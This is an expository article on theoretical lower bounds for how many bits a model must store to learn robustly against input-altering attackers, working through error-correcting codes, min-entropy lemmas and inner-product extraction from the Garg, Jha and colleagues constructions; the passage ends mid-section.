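# Parameter-count lower bounds for robust learning: how much a model must store to withstand an attacker

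## What robust learning is and how a model's size is counted

Machine learning turns a set of labelled examples into a model, a rule that assigns an answer to every new input. Robust learning also requires the answer to stay correct when an opponent slightly alters the input. Altered images have sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) traces the study of such attacks back more than twenty years, though it gained wide attention only with work on image classifiers between 2013 and 2015. Stronger attacks later defeated many of the defences that researchers proposed.

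Robustness may be hard to achieve partly because it requires a bigger model. A parameter-count lower bound is a theorem that no model below a certain size can solve a particular task robustly. The bounds described here are based on how much a model must store. Suppose each input contains two copies of a short message. The first copy is in plain form. The second is coded and has some bits of a long string, called the mask string, added to it. A short tag in the input specifies which bits. The mask string stays the same for the whole task and might be a billion bits long. The correct label depends on the message.

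Anyone with enough training examples can work out the mask string by encoding the clear copy and subtracting the result from the coded copy, which leaves the bits of the mask. A model doesn't need the mask for ordinary inputs, because it can read the message from the clear copy. But if an attacker overwrites the clear copy, the model can recover the message only from the coded copy, which requires the mask. A model that can store only a small fraction of the mask can then do little better than guess.

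The learner, the algorithm that turns examples into a model, can read the whole string off the data. But the model is too short to store the string, and the training data are no longer available when it makes a prediction. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) constructs tasks of this kind and proves how large a model they require.

### Risk and robust risk

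A learning task here consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of labels (0 and 1), a collection of distributions over the inputs, and a collection of hypotheses. A hypothesis h is a function that gives the correct label h(x) for each input x. One distribution D and one hypothesis h apply, but the learner does not know which. It receives examples, each an input drawn from D together with its label, and outputs a function f, the model. The model can be any function, including one outside the collection of hypotheses. A number λ sets the scale of the problem. Input length is polynomial in λ, and an algorithm counts as efficient if its running time is also polynomial in λ.

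The risk of a model is its probability of error on a fresh input:

risk = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

Guessing by coin flip has a risk of 1/2 on a two-label task. The lower bounds of Garg and colleagues show that short models have a risk above 1/3, and the proofs give a risk close to 1/2, so these models do about as well as guessing.

Now add an attacker, who receives x and returns an altered input x′. The two may differ in at most r symbols. The number of differing symbols is their Hamming distance, and r is the attacker's budget. Robust risk is the probability that the budget leaves room for a damaging change:

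robust risk = Pr[there is an x′ within distance r of x such that f(x′) ≠ h(x)].

Returning x unaltered is always within the budget, so robust risk is never below risk. The comparison is with the label of the original input, which suits the stop sign: a few stickers do not turn it into a different sign. (Other definitions ask for the right label of x′ instead.)

This formula assumes an attacker who finds a damaging change whenever one exists, however long the search takes. For an attacker with limited time, the definition has to specify an attack algorithm A, which receives the input, its right label and the model, and can draw further samples from D. The robust risk against A is the probability that the x′ it returns lies within the budget and satisfies f(x′) ≠ h(x). A learner is robust against efficient attackers if this probability is small for every efficient A. Garg and colleagues swap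 f and h in their printed formula for this case, giving h(x′) ≠ f(x), which would leave out the model's answer to the altered input. The sensible reading is f(x′) ≠ h(x), since their proofs bound the probability of that event.

Hanneke and Shaeiri study whether robustness requires more training data, rather than a larger model. They use the same notion of robust error, but with an arbitrary set of permitted alterations in place of the Hamming budget. Their bound depends on the VC dimension d of the hypotheses, which is the largest number of inputs that the collection can label in every possible way. If some hypothesis in the collection makes no robust errors, a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough to reach robust risk ε with probability 1 − δ. Ordinary learning has the same rate up to a constant factor, so robustness requires no extra examples beyond that factor in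 the worst case over data distributions, although earlier work had found that it requires more for particular distributions.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner does, however, train a great many models on random subsets of the data and have them vote on each input. They remark that the vote can be seen as a form of overparameterization, the use of more parameters than fitting the data seems to require, but add that this does not establish a formal equivalence. Their theorem does not limit how much the learner's output may store, which is the quantity the 2022 bounds concern. Those bounds hold for the short models no matter how many examples the learner has seen.

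### How a message survives an attack

Error-correcting codes make robust prediction possible on these tasks. Such a code spreads a message over more symbols than it needs, so a reader can recover the message after some symbols have changed. The 2022 constructions use Reed–Solomon codes. The k numbers in a message are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, and the codeword lists its values at the points 1, 2, …, n.

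Take k = 2 and n = 8, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The message (3, 2) gives the line 3 + 2x, and the codeword is

5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8.

Suppose an attacker changes any three of these values. The line 3 + 2x still passes through the other five. Any other line crosses it in at most one point, so it can match at most one unaltered value and the three altered ones, for a total of four. The reader can therefore recover the message by picking the line that matches five values. This is no longer guaranteed to work after four changes, because a wrong line could then match five values and the right one only four.

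A Reed–Solomon code can efficiently correct up to (n − k)/2 changed symbols. In the constructions, each symbol is a block of about log λ bits, and the attacker's budget is the number of blocks it can change.

An attacker with a budget of three can destroy a plain copy of the message (3, 2), which has only two symbols, but cannot destroy the codeword. A robust model therefore has to rely on the coded copy. Once the mask string is added to that copy, symbol by symbol, only a reader who can remove the mask can use the code.

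### Counting the size of a model

Engineers usually measure a network's size by its number of weights, the adjustable numbers in it. In the central theorems, "parameters" means bits instead, a measure that applies to any kind of model. A learner has model size p if it can output at most 2^p different models over all possible training sets and all its own random choices. A learner that always outputs the same function has model size 0, no matter how complicated the function is, and one that picks among 1,024 functions has size 10.

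The definition does not count the program that reads the model. A decoder for a Reed–Solomon code may take a thousand lines, but if those lines are the same whatever the data, they add nothing to p. The program cannot already contain the long string, except by luck, because a learner must succeed for every distribution and every hypothesis in the task, and so must be fixed before the string is chosen. The proofs fix the learner, draw the string at random, and show that a short model's average risk over the draws is high, so there must be particular strings on which the learner fails.

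Storing the string on a disk does not reduce the model's size either. If the learner fills a database from the training data and the predictor reads from it, then different contents give different functions f, so the database counts as part of the model. A stored copy of the training set counts for the same reason. A reference work compiled before the training data were drawn would not count towards the model's size, because it does not depend on the data, but that also means it would not help the model fit them.

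The test input also doesn't count toward the model's size, and the predictor may use everything in it. If inputs were as long as the string, the result would be weak, because a model that handles billion-bit inputs is expected to be large. Garg and colleagues avoid this by having each input refer to only a few positions of the string. Their inputs are about n log λ bits long, where n can be a far smaller power of λ than the length of the string.

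Dividing a lower bound in bits by the number of bits per weight gives a lower bound on the number of weights. A network with w weights of b bits each has at most 2^(wb) settings, so it can hold at most wb bits, and a lower bound of p bits requires w ≥ p/b. A bound of one billion bits requires at least 62.5 million weights at 16 bits each, or 250 million at 4 bits each. A trained network may hold fewer than wb bits, because many settings may compute the same function and training may never reach most of the others. The number of bits a trained weight actually holds therefore has to be measured.

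Counting weights alone can badly understate how much a network stores. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) constructs a network that fits N labelled points robustly, for sufficiently small alterations, with only about √N weights. For a million points, that is about a thousand weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. But each weight needs about √N bits of precision, which is also about a thousand, so the network still needs about a million bits and the smaller number of weights saves no storage.

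If a weight could have unlimited digits, a single one could store the whole string after its decimal point, and a bound on the number of weights would be meaningless. Garg and colleagues exclude real numbers of infinite precision from their results. They give the related reason that infinitely long inputs would require a new notion of efficient computation.

### Two limits on computing

Computing time is a resource, like model size, and it may be limited for the learner, the attacker, or both. An efficient learner or attacker must run in polynomial time, while an unbounded one has no time limit. Limiting either one's computing time affects how much storage robust learning takes, even though it doesn't limit storage directly.

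The reason is a cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. If the mask string comes from a generator, an unbounded learner can try all seeds, find the right one and store only that. An efficient learner can read the long string from the data but cannot feasibly recover the seed, so it has to store the string itself.

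Digital signatures make it possible to exploit limits on an attacker's computing power. A signature is a short proof of origin that anyone can check but no efficient algorithm can forge. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) had already used signatures to build a classifier that only computationally unbounded attackers can fool. The paper defines the attack as a game, as is common in cryptography. A challenger trains a model and gives the attacker a test input, and the attacker wins by returning a nearby input that the model gets wrong. Earlier work had mostly limited the learner's computing power instead, showing that robust models may exist but be infeasible to find.

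The main 2022 theorem extends both limits to model size. It assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on typical outputs. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, one can choose polynomials α and β in λ, with β much larger than α, and obtain two tasks with short inputs.

In the first task, the labels depend on a label string of α bits, and the coded part of each input carries a mask string of β bits. Both strings are expanded from seeds of λ bits. An unbounded learner can learn robustly with a model of about λ bits. An efficient learner needs a model of about α bits to be accurate on unaltered inputs and about β bits to be robust.

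The second task has a key string of α bits, which unlocks a backup copy of the label. A model of constant size is robust against efficient attackers, and an efficient learner can produce it. Robustness against unbounded attackers requires about α bits, whether or not the learner is efficient.

The detailed theorems are a little weaker than "about β" suggests, because the bound for robust learning loses a logarithmic factor. With c standing for a small constant, these are the model sizes for robust learning in the four combinations of learner and attacker:

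| Learner | Attacker | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Unbounded | 2λ bits suffice | more than α/2 bits necessary |
| Unbounded | Efficient | 2λ bits suffice | 0 bits suffice |
| Efficient | Unbounded | more than cβ/log λ bits necessary, α + β suffice | more than α/2 bits necessary |
| Efficient | Efficient | more than cβ/log λ bits necessary, α + β suffice | 0 bits suffice |

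Each task isolates one limit. In the first, the attacker's computing power makes no difference, since the damaging attack consists of overwriting symbols at random and any efficient algorithm can do that. In the second, only the attacker's power matters. To get a sense of scale, take λ = 1,000, α = λ² and β = λ³. The two seeds then fill 2,000 bits, the label string a million and the mask string a billion. (The theorems concern growth as λ increases, so the figures are an illustration and no guarantee at λ = 1,000.)

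Both tasks are artificial, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but whether anything similar happens in real-world problems is an open question. Each proof starts with a uniformly random string and a model too short to hold it, and uses min-entropy to measure how well someone with the model could guess the string.

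## Min-entropy: what a short model leaves unknown

Suppose someone has a trained model and one attempt to guess the entire long string underlying the task. Their chance of success measures how much the model reveals about the string. The chance is 1 if the model contains the whole string. An empty model leaves the chance at its value before training, which is 2^-n for a uniformly random string of n bits.

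Cryptographers put such chances on a logarithmic scale. The min-entropy of a random value X is

H∞(X) = −log max_x Pr[X = x],

where the maximum runs over all possible values x and logarithms are to base 2. The best blind guess is always the likeliest value, so k bits of min-entropy mean that the best guess succeeds with probability 2^-k. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a uniformly random string of n bits has n, the most that a string of that length can have. Reyzin (2011), in *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography*, calls the ability to guess a value in a single attempt an important measure of its quality, particularly where security is at stake.

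A model only has to predict labels, not the whole string, so the proofs must show that the labels are unpredictable. They do this by extracting each label, a single bit, from a string that is hard to guess as a whole.

### Why Shannon entropy will not do

Shannon entropy is the better-known measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has probability q, its surprisal is log(1/q), which is larger for rarer outcomes. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, and min-entropy is the smallest. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (Rubboli, Regula et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a loaded die whose faces have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Its Shannon entropy is 17/8, or about 2.1 bits. Its min-entropy is 1 bit, because anyone who always bets on the first face wins half the time.

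The gap between average surprisal and min-entropy can be large for long strings. For example, a 1,000-bit string might be all zeros half the time and uniformly random otherwise. The all-zeros string has a surprisal of about 1 bit. Every other string has probability 2^-1001, and so a surprisal of 1,001 bits, and together these strings make up about half the probability. The average surprisal is therefore about 501 bits, roughly half the string's length, while the min-entropy stays at about 1 bit however long the string is.

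A size bound based on Shannon entropy would be false for this distribution. Suppose the mask string is drawn from it and the message alone determines the label. A predictor that always assumes a mask of zeros has size 0. When an attacker overwrites the clear copy of the message, this predictor still decodes the coded copy correctly for half of the draws of the mask, and does about as well as a coin flip for the other half. Its average robust risk is about 1/4, which is below the 1/3 that the theorems rule out for short models, even though the mask has about 501 bits of Shannon entropy.

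Trevisan and Roch (2005), in *Notes for Lecture 17*, describe a more extreme source of n-bit strings, which outputs all zeros except with probability 2^-100. Its Shannon entropy still grows in proportion to n, but the constant is about 2^-100, so the entropy is small unless n is enormous. They use this source to show that Shannon entropy is the wrong measure of usable randomness. The output is almost always the same string, so no procedure can turn it into nearly uniform bits with only a little outside randomness to help.

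Shannon entropy measures how far one can compress a long series of independent draws, because the surprisals average out over many draws. A robust learning task has only one mask string, so there is nothing to average over, and Shannon entropy is not the right measure.

The proofs start from a uniformly random string, for which the two measures agree. They can differ on the distribution of the string given the model, because a learner may produce models that make this distribution very uneven.

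### Averaging over the possible models

The model is random too, since it depends on the string, the training examples and any random choices the learner makes. Call it Z. Each possible model z leaves its own chance of a correct guess, max_x Pr[X = x | Z = z], and some models may give away far more than others. To sum this up in one number, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, define the average-case min-entropy

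H̃∞(X | Z) = −log E_z [ max_x Pr[X = x | Z = z] ],

where E_z is the average over models, each weighted by its probability. The formula first averages the chance of a correct guess and then takes the logarithm.

Dodis and colleagues were studying how to make cryptographic keys from fingerprints and iris scans. Two scans of the same finger are rarely identical, so the system stores a short public string, called a sketch, that lets it recover the original reading from a later one that is close to it. The sketch depends on the fingerprint and so reveals something about it. They wanted to know how hard the fingerprint is to guess for someone who has read the sketch. In robust learning, the model corresponds to the sketch and the long string to the fingerprint.

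For example, let X be uniformly random on n bits. If the first ten bits of X are all zero, which happens with probability 1/1,024, the model stores X in full. Otherwise it stores only a flag saying that they are not all zero. The flag rules out one string in 1,024 and leaves the rest equally likely, so X still has almost n bits of min-entropy given the flag, but none when the model has stored it in full.

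There are several ways to combine these two cases into one figure. For n = 1,000 they give very different answers:

| Measure | Value in bits | Chance of a correct guess it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over models | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the min-entropies | about 999 | about 2^-999 |
| Average-case min-entropy | about 10 | about 1 in 1,024 |

With probability 2^-10 the model contains the string and the guess is certain to be right. The remaining cases add only 2^-n to the chance of success. The guesser's total chance is therefore 2^-10 + 2^-n. Its negative logarithm is just under 10, and only the average-case value matches this.

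The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. An average of success probabilities is itself a success probability, the one that applies before anyone knows which model the learner will produce. An average of their logarithms corresponds instead to their geometric mean, which has no such meaning and can be tiny even when one of the probabilities is 1. Dodis and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-bit secret and a string the attacker can see. If the string begins with a zero, the secret is equal to it; otherwise, the secret is random and unrelated to it. The min-entropy is 0 in half of the cases and 1,000 in the other half. The mean of 500 suggests a secure secret, yet an attacker who repeats the visible string is right slightly more than half the time. The average-case min-entropy is slightly less than 1 bit, which matches that success rate. Since a geometric mean never exceeds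 the ordinary mean, taking logarithms first can only overstate how much remains unknown.

The worst-case figure errs in the other direction. It is useful when a guarantee must hold for every value of the side information, however improbable, but it is useless for bounding a model's size because a single bit can reduce it to 0. For example, a one-bit model might record whether the string is all zeros. If the answer is yes, which happens with probability 2^-n, the string is known, so the worst-case value falls from n to 0. Rubboli and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the worst-case measure can drop by much more than the length of the side information. The average-case value falls only from n to n − 1, because the "yes" and "no" cases each contribute 2^-n to the probability of a correct guess, exactly twice the probability without the model.

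### A p-bit model removes at most p bits

That doubling follows a general rule. Someone guessing a uniformly random three-bit string blindly is right with probability 1/8. A one-bit model has two possible values, so its holder has two possible guesses. At most two of the eight strings can lead to a correct guess, so the probability of guessing correctly is at most 2/8. A three-bit model would allow eight guesses, enough for every string.

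The size lemma, which Dodis and colleagues prove in a somewhat more general form, extends this count to strings that are not uniform. If Z has at most 2^p possible values, then

H̃∞(X | Z) ≥ H∞(X) − p.

For the proof, write out the average chance of a correct guess as a sum over models:

Σ_z Pr[Z = z] · max_x Pr[X = x | Z = z] = Σ_z max_x Pr[X = x and Z = z].

The two sides are equal because multiplying the conditional probability of x by the probability of z gives the probability that both occur. Both can't occur more often than x alone, so every term on the right is at most max_x Pr[X = x], which is 2^-H∞(X). There are at most 2^p terms. The sum is therefore at most 2^p · 2^-H∞(X), and taking minus the logarithm gives the lemma. (Adding up over all possible models is also how the union bound works in the law of robustness, a result about smooth models.)

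A second proof, which needs no algebra, adapts an argument in *Robust Cryptography in the Noisy-Quantum-Storage Model* (2008) that also covers opponents with quantum memory. Suppose the holder of the model guesses the string correctly with probability s. Someone without the model can pick one of the 2^p possible models at random and guess as the holder would. The pick is right with probability 2^-p, so this strategy succeeds with probability at least s · 2^-p. No strategy without the model can succeed with probability greater than 2^-H∞(X), so s is at most 2^p · 2^-H∞(X).

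For a uniformly random string, the lemma cannot be strengthened. If a fixed rule determines the learner's model from the string, each model that can occur adds exactly 2^-n to the chance of a correct guess, however the rule divides up the strings. In the ten-bit example, 2^(n−10) models contain a full string and one contains the flag. Dividing their number by 2^n gives 2^-10 + 2^-n, the chance found above. Model size depends on every model the learner can output, including the rare ones. The learner in the example nearly always outputs the flag, but its size is slightly more than n − 10 bits because it can also output any of those full strings.

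The general form of the lemma also covers extra information C that the predictor has when it runs, such as a reference work. In that case, H̃∞(X | Z, C) is at least H̃∞(X | C) − p. If the reference work is independent of the string, H̃∞(X | C) equals H∞(X), so the loss is still at most p bits.

Dodis and colleagues take the lemma as a reason to keep sketches short, because a sketch of p bits can lower the fingerprint's min-entropy by at most p bits. A lower bound on model size uses the same inequality in reverse to show that a model must be long if it makes a random string easy to guess.

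### The model the learner actually produces

The size lemma concerns an average over models, but a predictor works with one particular model. The average alone doesn't exclude the possibility that this model gives everything away. Dodis and colleagues limit how often that can happen with a second lemma. For any ε between 0 and 1, except with probability at most ε, the learner produces a model z for which

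H∞(X | Z = z) ≥ H̃∞(X | Z) − log(1/ε).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can lie far above its mean. Let g(z) be the chance of a correct guess given model z, and let m be its average over models, so that m = 2^-H̃∞(X | Z). Call a model bad if g(z) is greater than m/ε, and let q be the probability that the learner produces a bad model. Bad models contribute at least q · m/ε to the average. This contribution cannot exceed m, so q ≤ ε. For every other model, g(z) is at most m/ε. Taking minus the logarithm gives the stated bound, because dividing by ε subtracts log(1/ε) bits.

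In the ten-bit example, the lemma with ε = 1/32 guarantees that just under 5 bits remain, except with probability 1/32. Almost all n bits actually remain, except with probability 1/1,024. The lemma's bound is loose here because it uses only the average, and an average of 10 bits could also come from models that all leave about 10.

The same argument relates the worst-case and average-case measures. Dodis and colleagues point out that one can discard the bad models. This changes the joint distribution of string and model by a statistical distance of at most ε, so no event's probability changes by more than ε. The worst-case value is then at least the original average-case value minus log(1/ε). In the ten-bit example, the worst-case measure is misleading only because a rare event determines its value, and discarding the models that contain the string raises it from 0 to almost n.

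### A 1,000-bit string and a 500-bit model

Let X be a uniformly random string of 1,000 bits, and let the learner's model be 500 bits long. A guess at X made without the model succeeds with probability 2^-1000. By the size lemma, access to the model raises this probability by a factor of at most 2^500, to at most 2^-500, so the average-case min-entropy of X given the model is at least 500 bits.

To say something about the model the learner actually produces, one has to choose ε. A smaller ε makes exceptions rarer but guarantees less:

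| Probability of an exception, at most | Min-entropy that otherwise remains, at least |
|---|---|
| 2^-20 (about one in a million) | 480 bits |
| 2^-100 | 400 bits |
| 2^-250 | 250 bits |
| 2^-500 | 0 bits |

The third row splits the 500 bits evenly. At least 250 bits remain unknown, except with probability 2^-250, or about 5 in 10^76. Garg and colleagues use the same even split in their proof for the α-bit label string. A model of at most α/2 bits leaves at least α/2 bits unknown on average, and more than α/4 except with probability at most 2^(−α/4). If α is a million, a model of half a million bits leaves more than 250,000 bits of the label string unknown in all but a negligible share of cases. Garg and colleagues apply the same bounds to the key string in their second task.

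A cleverly designed learner can come close to these limits. For example, its model could store bits 251 to 749 of the string if the first 250 bits are all zero, and only a flag otherwise. That makes 2^499 + 1 possible models, few enough for a size of 500 bits. With probability 2^-250, the holder of the model knows the first 749 bits and has only 251 left to guess. So the third row of the table could not be improved much without an assumption about how the learner chooses its models.

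A more sensible learner always stores the first 500 bits. Every model then leaves exactly 500 bits of min-entropy, but the unknown bits are all in the second half of the string, and anyone holding the model knows the first half exactly. A string with high min-entropy is therefore hard to guess as a whole, though many of its bits may be known. If the label were one bit of the string, at a random position given in the input, this learner would be right whenever the position fell in the first half and could flip a coin otherwise, for a risk of 1/4. To prevent this, the label has to depend on many positions at once.

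The number of training examples doesn't appear in either lemma. The examples affect the predictor only through the model, and both proofs allow the model to depend on the string in any way. The proofs even cover a learner that is given the whole string, which is the most any training set could reveal about it. That learner still has to output one of 2^500 models, and the predictor receives nothing else. More examples may change which 500 bits the learner keeps, but it still can't keep more than 500.

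Computing time is absent for the same reason, provided the string is truly random. If an efficient generator expands a 1,000-bit seed into a billion-bit mask, there are at most 2^1000 possible masks, and the most likely one has a probability of at least 2^-1000. The mask therefore has at most 1,000 bits of min-entropy, however long it is. The size lemma guarantees nothing for a model of 1,000 bits or more, so a bound for strings that only look random must also use the limit on the learner's computing time.

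## From an unpredictable string to an unpredictable label

Suppose each label were a single bit of the label string P, at a random position given in the input. A model that stored 990 of P's 1,000 bits and guessed the others would be right 99.5% of the time. Garg and colleagues rule this out by making each label depend on many bits of P at once.

### A label that mixes many bits

In the simplest version of their task, the input x is a uniformly random string of the same length n as P, and the label is the inner product of the two strings modulo 2:

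⟨x, P⟩ = x₁P₁ + x₂P₂ + … + xₙPₙ (mod 2).

A 1 in x selects the bit of P at the same position, and a 0 skips it. The label is 0 if the selected bits contain an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. For example, if P is 10110 and x is 11010, x selects the first, second and fourth bits. These are 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 0.

If x selects even one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the label is a coin toss, whatever the other selected bits add up to. Take the model that stores 990 of 1,000 bits. With probability 2^-10, x skips all ten missing bits and the label is certain. Otherwise the label is a fair coin. The predictor is therefore right with probability

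2^-10 · 1 + (1 − 2^-10) · 1/2 = 1/2 + 2^-11,

or about 50.05%. Storing 990 bits improves on blind guessing by only a twentieth of a percentage point.

This calculation assumes that the model leaves exactly ten separate bits unknown. A learner could instead store a scrambled summary of P, which would spread the uncertainty over the whole string. The proof has to cover every such choice, so it can use only the remaining min-entropy.

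### The extraction theorem

Suppose P has at least k bits of min-entropy and x is uniformly random and independent of P. By the extraction theorem, the pair (x, ⟨x, P⟩) is within statistical distance ½ · 2^(−k/2) of (x, c), where c is a fair coin independent of x. The label ⟨x, P⟩ therefore looks almost like a coin toss even to someone who knows x. The theorem is a special case of the leftover hash lemma, a standard tool for turning hard-to-guess strings into nearly uniform bits.

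This distance limits how accurately the label can be predicted. If the label is 0 with probability q for a given x, the best guess is right with probability 1/2 + |q − 1/2|, where |q − 1/2| is the label's distance from a fair coin. Averaging over x shows that no predictor can be right with probability above 1/2 + ½ · 2^(−k/2). The limit is about 51.6% with 10 bits of min-entropy, and with 40 bits the advantage over guessing is at most one in two million.

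For the proof, let b(x) be the probability that the label is 0 minus the probability that it is 1, for a fixed x and a random P. The label's distance from a fair coin is then |b(x)|/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |b(x)| is at most the square root of the average of b(x)², so

distance = ½ · E_x |b(x)| ≤ ½ · √(E_x b(x)²).

Squares are useful because they can be expressed by comparing the labels that two strings give. If P and P′ are drawn independently from the same distribution, and each gives x the label 0 with probability q, then their labels agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² and differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The first probability minus the second is (2q − 1)², which is b(x)².

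Now hold P and P′ fixed and average over x. If the two strings are equal, their labels agree for every x, which contributes 1. If they differ at some position i, group the inputs into pairs that are identical except at position i. Flipping xᵢ changes the label of whichever string has a 1 there and leaves the other label alone. The labels therefore agree for one input in each pair and differ for the other, which contributes 0. Only the equal strings count:

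E_x b(x)² = Pr[P = P′].

The right-hand side is the collision probability, the chance that two independent draws of P are equal, which is the sum of Pr[P = s]² over all strings s. Each Pr[P = s] is at most 2^-k and these probabilities sum to 1, so the collision probability is at most 2^-k. Taking the square root and halving gives the theorem.

In their proof, Garg and colleagues give equal strings a weight of 1/2 instead of 1, which makes the final bound too small by a factor of √2. The error shows at k = 0, where the string is known and every label is certain. The distance is then exactly 1/2, but the printed formula gives about 0.35. Their theorem still holds, because it only claims a distance of at most ε when k is at least 2 log(1/ε), and the corrected bound is at most ε/2 for those k.

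For the model that stores 990 bits outright, the theorem's limit of 51.6% is far above the true 50.05%. Here b(x) is 1 or −1 for one input in 1,024 and 0 for the rest. The average of |b(x)| is therefore 2^-10, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step bounds it by the square root of the average of b(x)², which is 2^-5, or 32 times larger.

Other models come much closer to the limit. Suppose the learner applies a fixed, randomly chosen function to P and stores the 990-bit result. About 1,024 candidates for P remain, scattered without any pattern among all 2^1000 strings. A predictor with unlimited computing time could list them, compute the label each gives, and choose the most common one. On average, about 13 more than half of the candidates give that label, so this predictor is right about 51.2% of the time, which is better than with the plain copy but still little better than guessing.

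The theorem also gives a limit for all models of a given size. For a model z that leaves a chance g(z) of guessing P, the advantage over a coin toss is at most ½ · √g(z). The average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, so a learner's average advantage is at most ½ · 2^(−k/2), where k is now the average-case min-entropy of P given the model. If P is uniformly random on α bits and the learner has size p, then k is at least α − p, and

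success probability ≤ 1/2 + ½ · 2^(−(α − p)/2).

For the risk to fall to 1/3, the second term must reach 1/6, which requires p ≥ α − 2 log 3. Even this modest performance therefore requires a learner whose size is within four bits of the length of P.

### Short inputs from a long string

In this simple version, the input is as long as the string. Garg and colleagues shorten it with a sampler, a function that turns a short random seed u into a set of t positions in P. The input contains u and a random message m of t bits. Writing P_u for the bits of P at the chosen positions, the label is

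⟨m, P_u⟩ (mod 2).

The predictor can compute which positions matter from u, but the learner must fix what it stores before the test input arrives. Suppose it kept only the first half of a million-bit string. A random set of 1,000 positions contains about 500 from the missing half, and the chance of fewer than 400 is below one in 100 million. Listing 1,000 random positions would take about 20,000 bits, at about 20 bits each. A sampler computes them all from a shorter seed, whose length need only grow as a small power of the length of P.

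A model can reduce the uncertainty about P without revealing any particular bit. For example, a learner could store 500,000 sums modulo 2: the first bit plus the second, the third plus the fourth, and so on. Given this model, each bit of P on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, although half of the min-entropy is gone. A sample of 1,000 positions rarely contains more than one or two complete pairs, so nearly all of its bits remain unknown. The sample is therefore harder to guess per bit than the whole string.

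The proof needs a guarantee that the sample is never much easier to guess, per bit, than the whole string. A string's rate is its min-entropy divided by its length. By the sampler lemma, if P has rate μ, then (u, P_u) is within a small statistical distance of a pair (u, Y), where Y is a t-bit string with rate at least μ − κ. The designer can make the loss κ as small as desired. The sample must be large enough that its averages are close to those of the whole string, because a single position from a half-known string is known half the time.

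Garg and colleagues take this lemma from Vadhan (2004), who studied cryptography against opponents with limited memory in *Constructing Locally Computable Extractors and Cryptosystems in the Bounded-Storage Model*. Nisan and Zuckerman had already shown that a random sample roughly preserves the rate, but with the loss of a logarithmic factor. Vadhan replaced that factor with an arbitrarily small subtraction from the rate. His general method, which he calls "sample-then-extract", picks a few positions and then applies an extractor to the bits there. The labels in the 2022 task follow this method, with the inner product as the extractor.

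### A size bound for every learner

Let P be a truly random string of α bits, and let the learner's size be at most α/2. By the two entropy lemmas, P still has more than α/4 bits of min-entropy given the model, except with probability at most 2^(−α/4).

Outside this rare exception, P has a rate above 1/4. For large enough λ, the loss κ is below 1/20, so the sampled bits are close to a string with more than t/5 bits of min-entropy. The message m is fresh and uniformly random, so by the extraction theorem the label is within ½ · 2^(−t/10), plus the sampler's error, of a fair coin. For t = 1,000, the extraction term is 2^(−101). The full task also puts a masked, coded copy of m in the input, but this doesn't help the predictor, which already has m and learns nothing about P from the mask.

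The predictor's probability of being right is therefore at most

1/2 + ½ · 2^(−t/10) + (sampler's error) + 2^(−α/4).

The last term accounts for the rare models that reveal too much, on which the predictor might always be right. The terms after the 1/2 go to zero as λ grows. Garg and colleagues state the result as a risk above 3/8. Their final theorem uses the lower bound of 1/3, which leaves room for the switch from a random P to a pseudorandom one.

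The choice of α/2 is a convenience. A model of 0.99α bits still leaves P with a positive rate, and the same argument works with a smaller κ, though λ may have to be larger before the risk exceeds 3/8.

Like the entropy lemmas, the bound holds for any number of examples and any amount of computing time. It also covers test inputs that appeared in the training data, because the predictor can look up their labels only if the model stores them.

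### About α bits are enough

The lower bound is close to the best possible, since a learner can find P and store it. Every example gives a linear equation in the unknown bits. Suppose P has three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 0 and 0. Then, modulo 2,

P₁ + P₂ = 1, P₂ + P₃ = 0, P₁ + P₂ + P₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives P₃ = 1. The second then gives P₂ = 1 and the first gives P₁ = 0. Gaussian elimination solves such systems efficiently for any number of unknowns.

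When x is as long as P, a wrong string gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs. It therefore fits α + 10 random examples with probability 2^−(α+10). There are fewer than 2^α wrong strings, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below 2^−10.

With a sampler, some wrong strings may differ from P only at positions the seeds rarely select. These strings seldom give a wrong label, so the learner does not have to rule them out and can output any string that fits all the examples. A string with a risk above ε fits N examples with probability at most e^(−εN), so about (α ln 2)/ε examples are enough to eliminate all such strings with high probability. For a million-bit string and a risk of 1%, that is about 70 million examples, although the model still takes only α bits.

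This method depends on correct labels. If a fraction of them are wrong at random, the task becomes learning parity with noise, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

Training may also take far more memory than the finished model. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) discusses earlier results on learners that receive examples one at a time. To learn an inner product with a hidden string of d bits, such a learner needs either working memory proportional to d² or a number of examples exponential in d. This extra memory does not affect the bound, which applies only to the size of the model the learner outputs.

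### When accuracy requires remembering the training data

In the inner-product task, the model must be large because it has to store a long rule. Brown and colleagues' own result gives a different reason for large models. They construct tasks in which an accurate model must store details of individual training examples, including details that have nothing to do with the rule.

Their measure is the conditional mutual information

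I(X; M | D) = H(X | D) − H(X | M, D),

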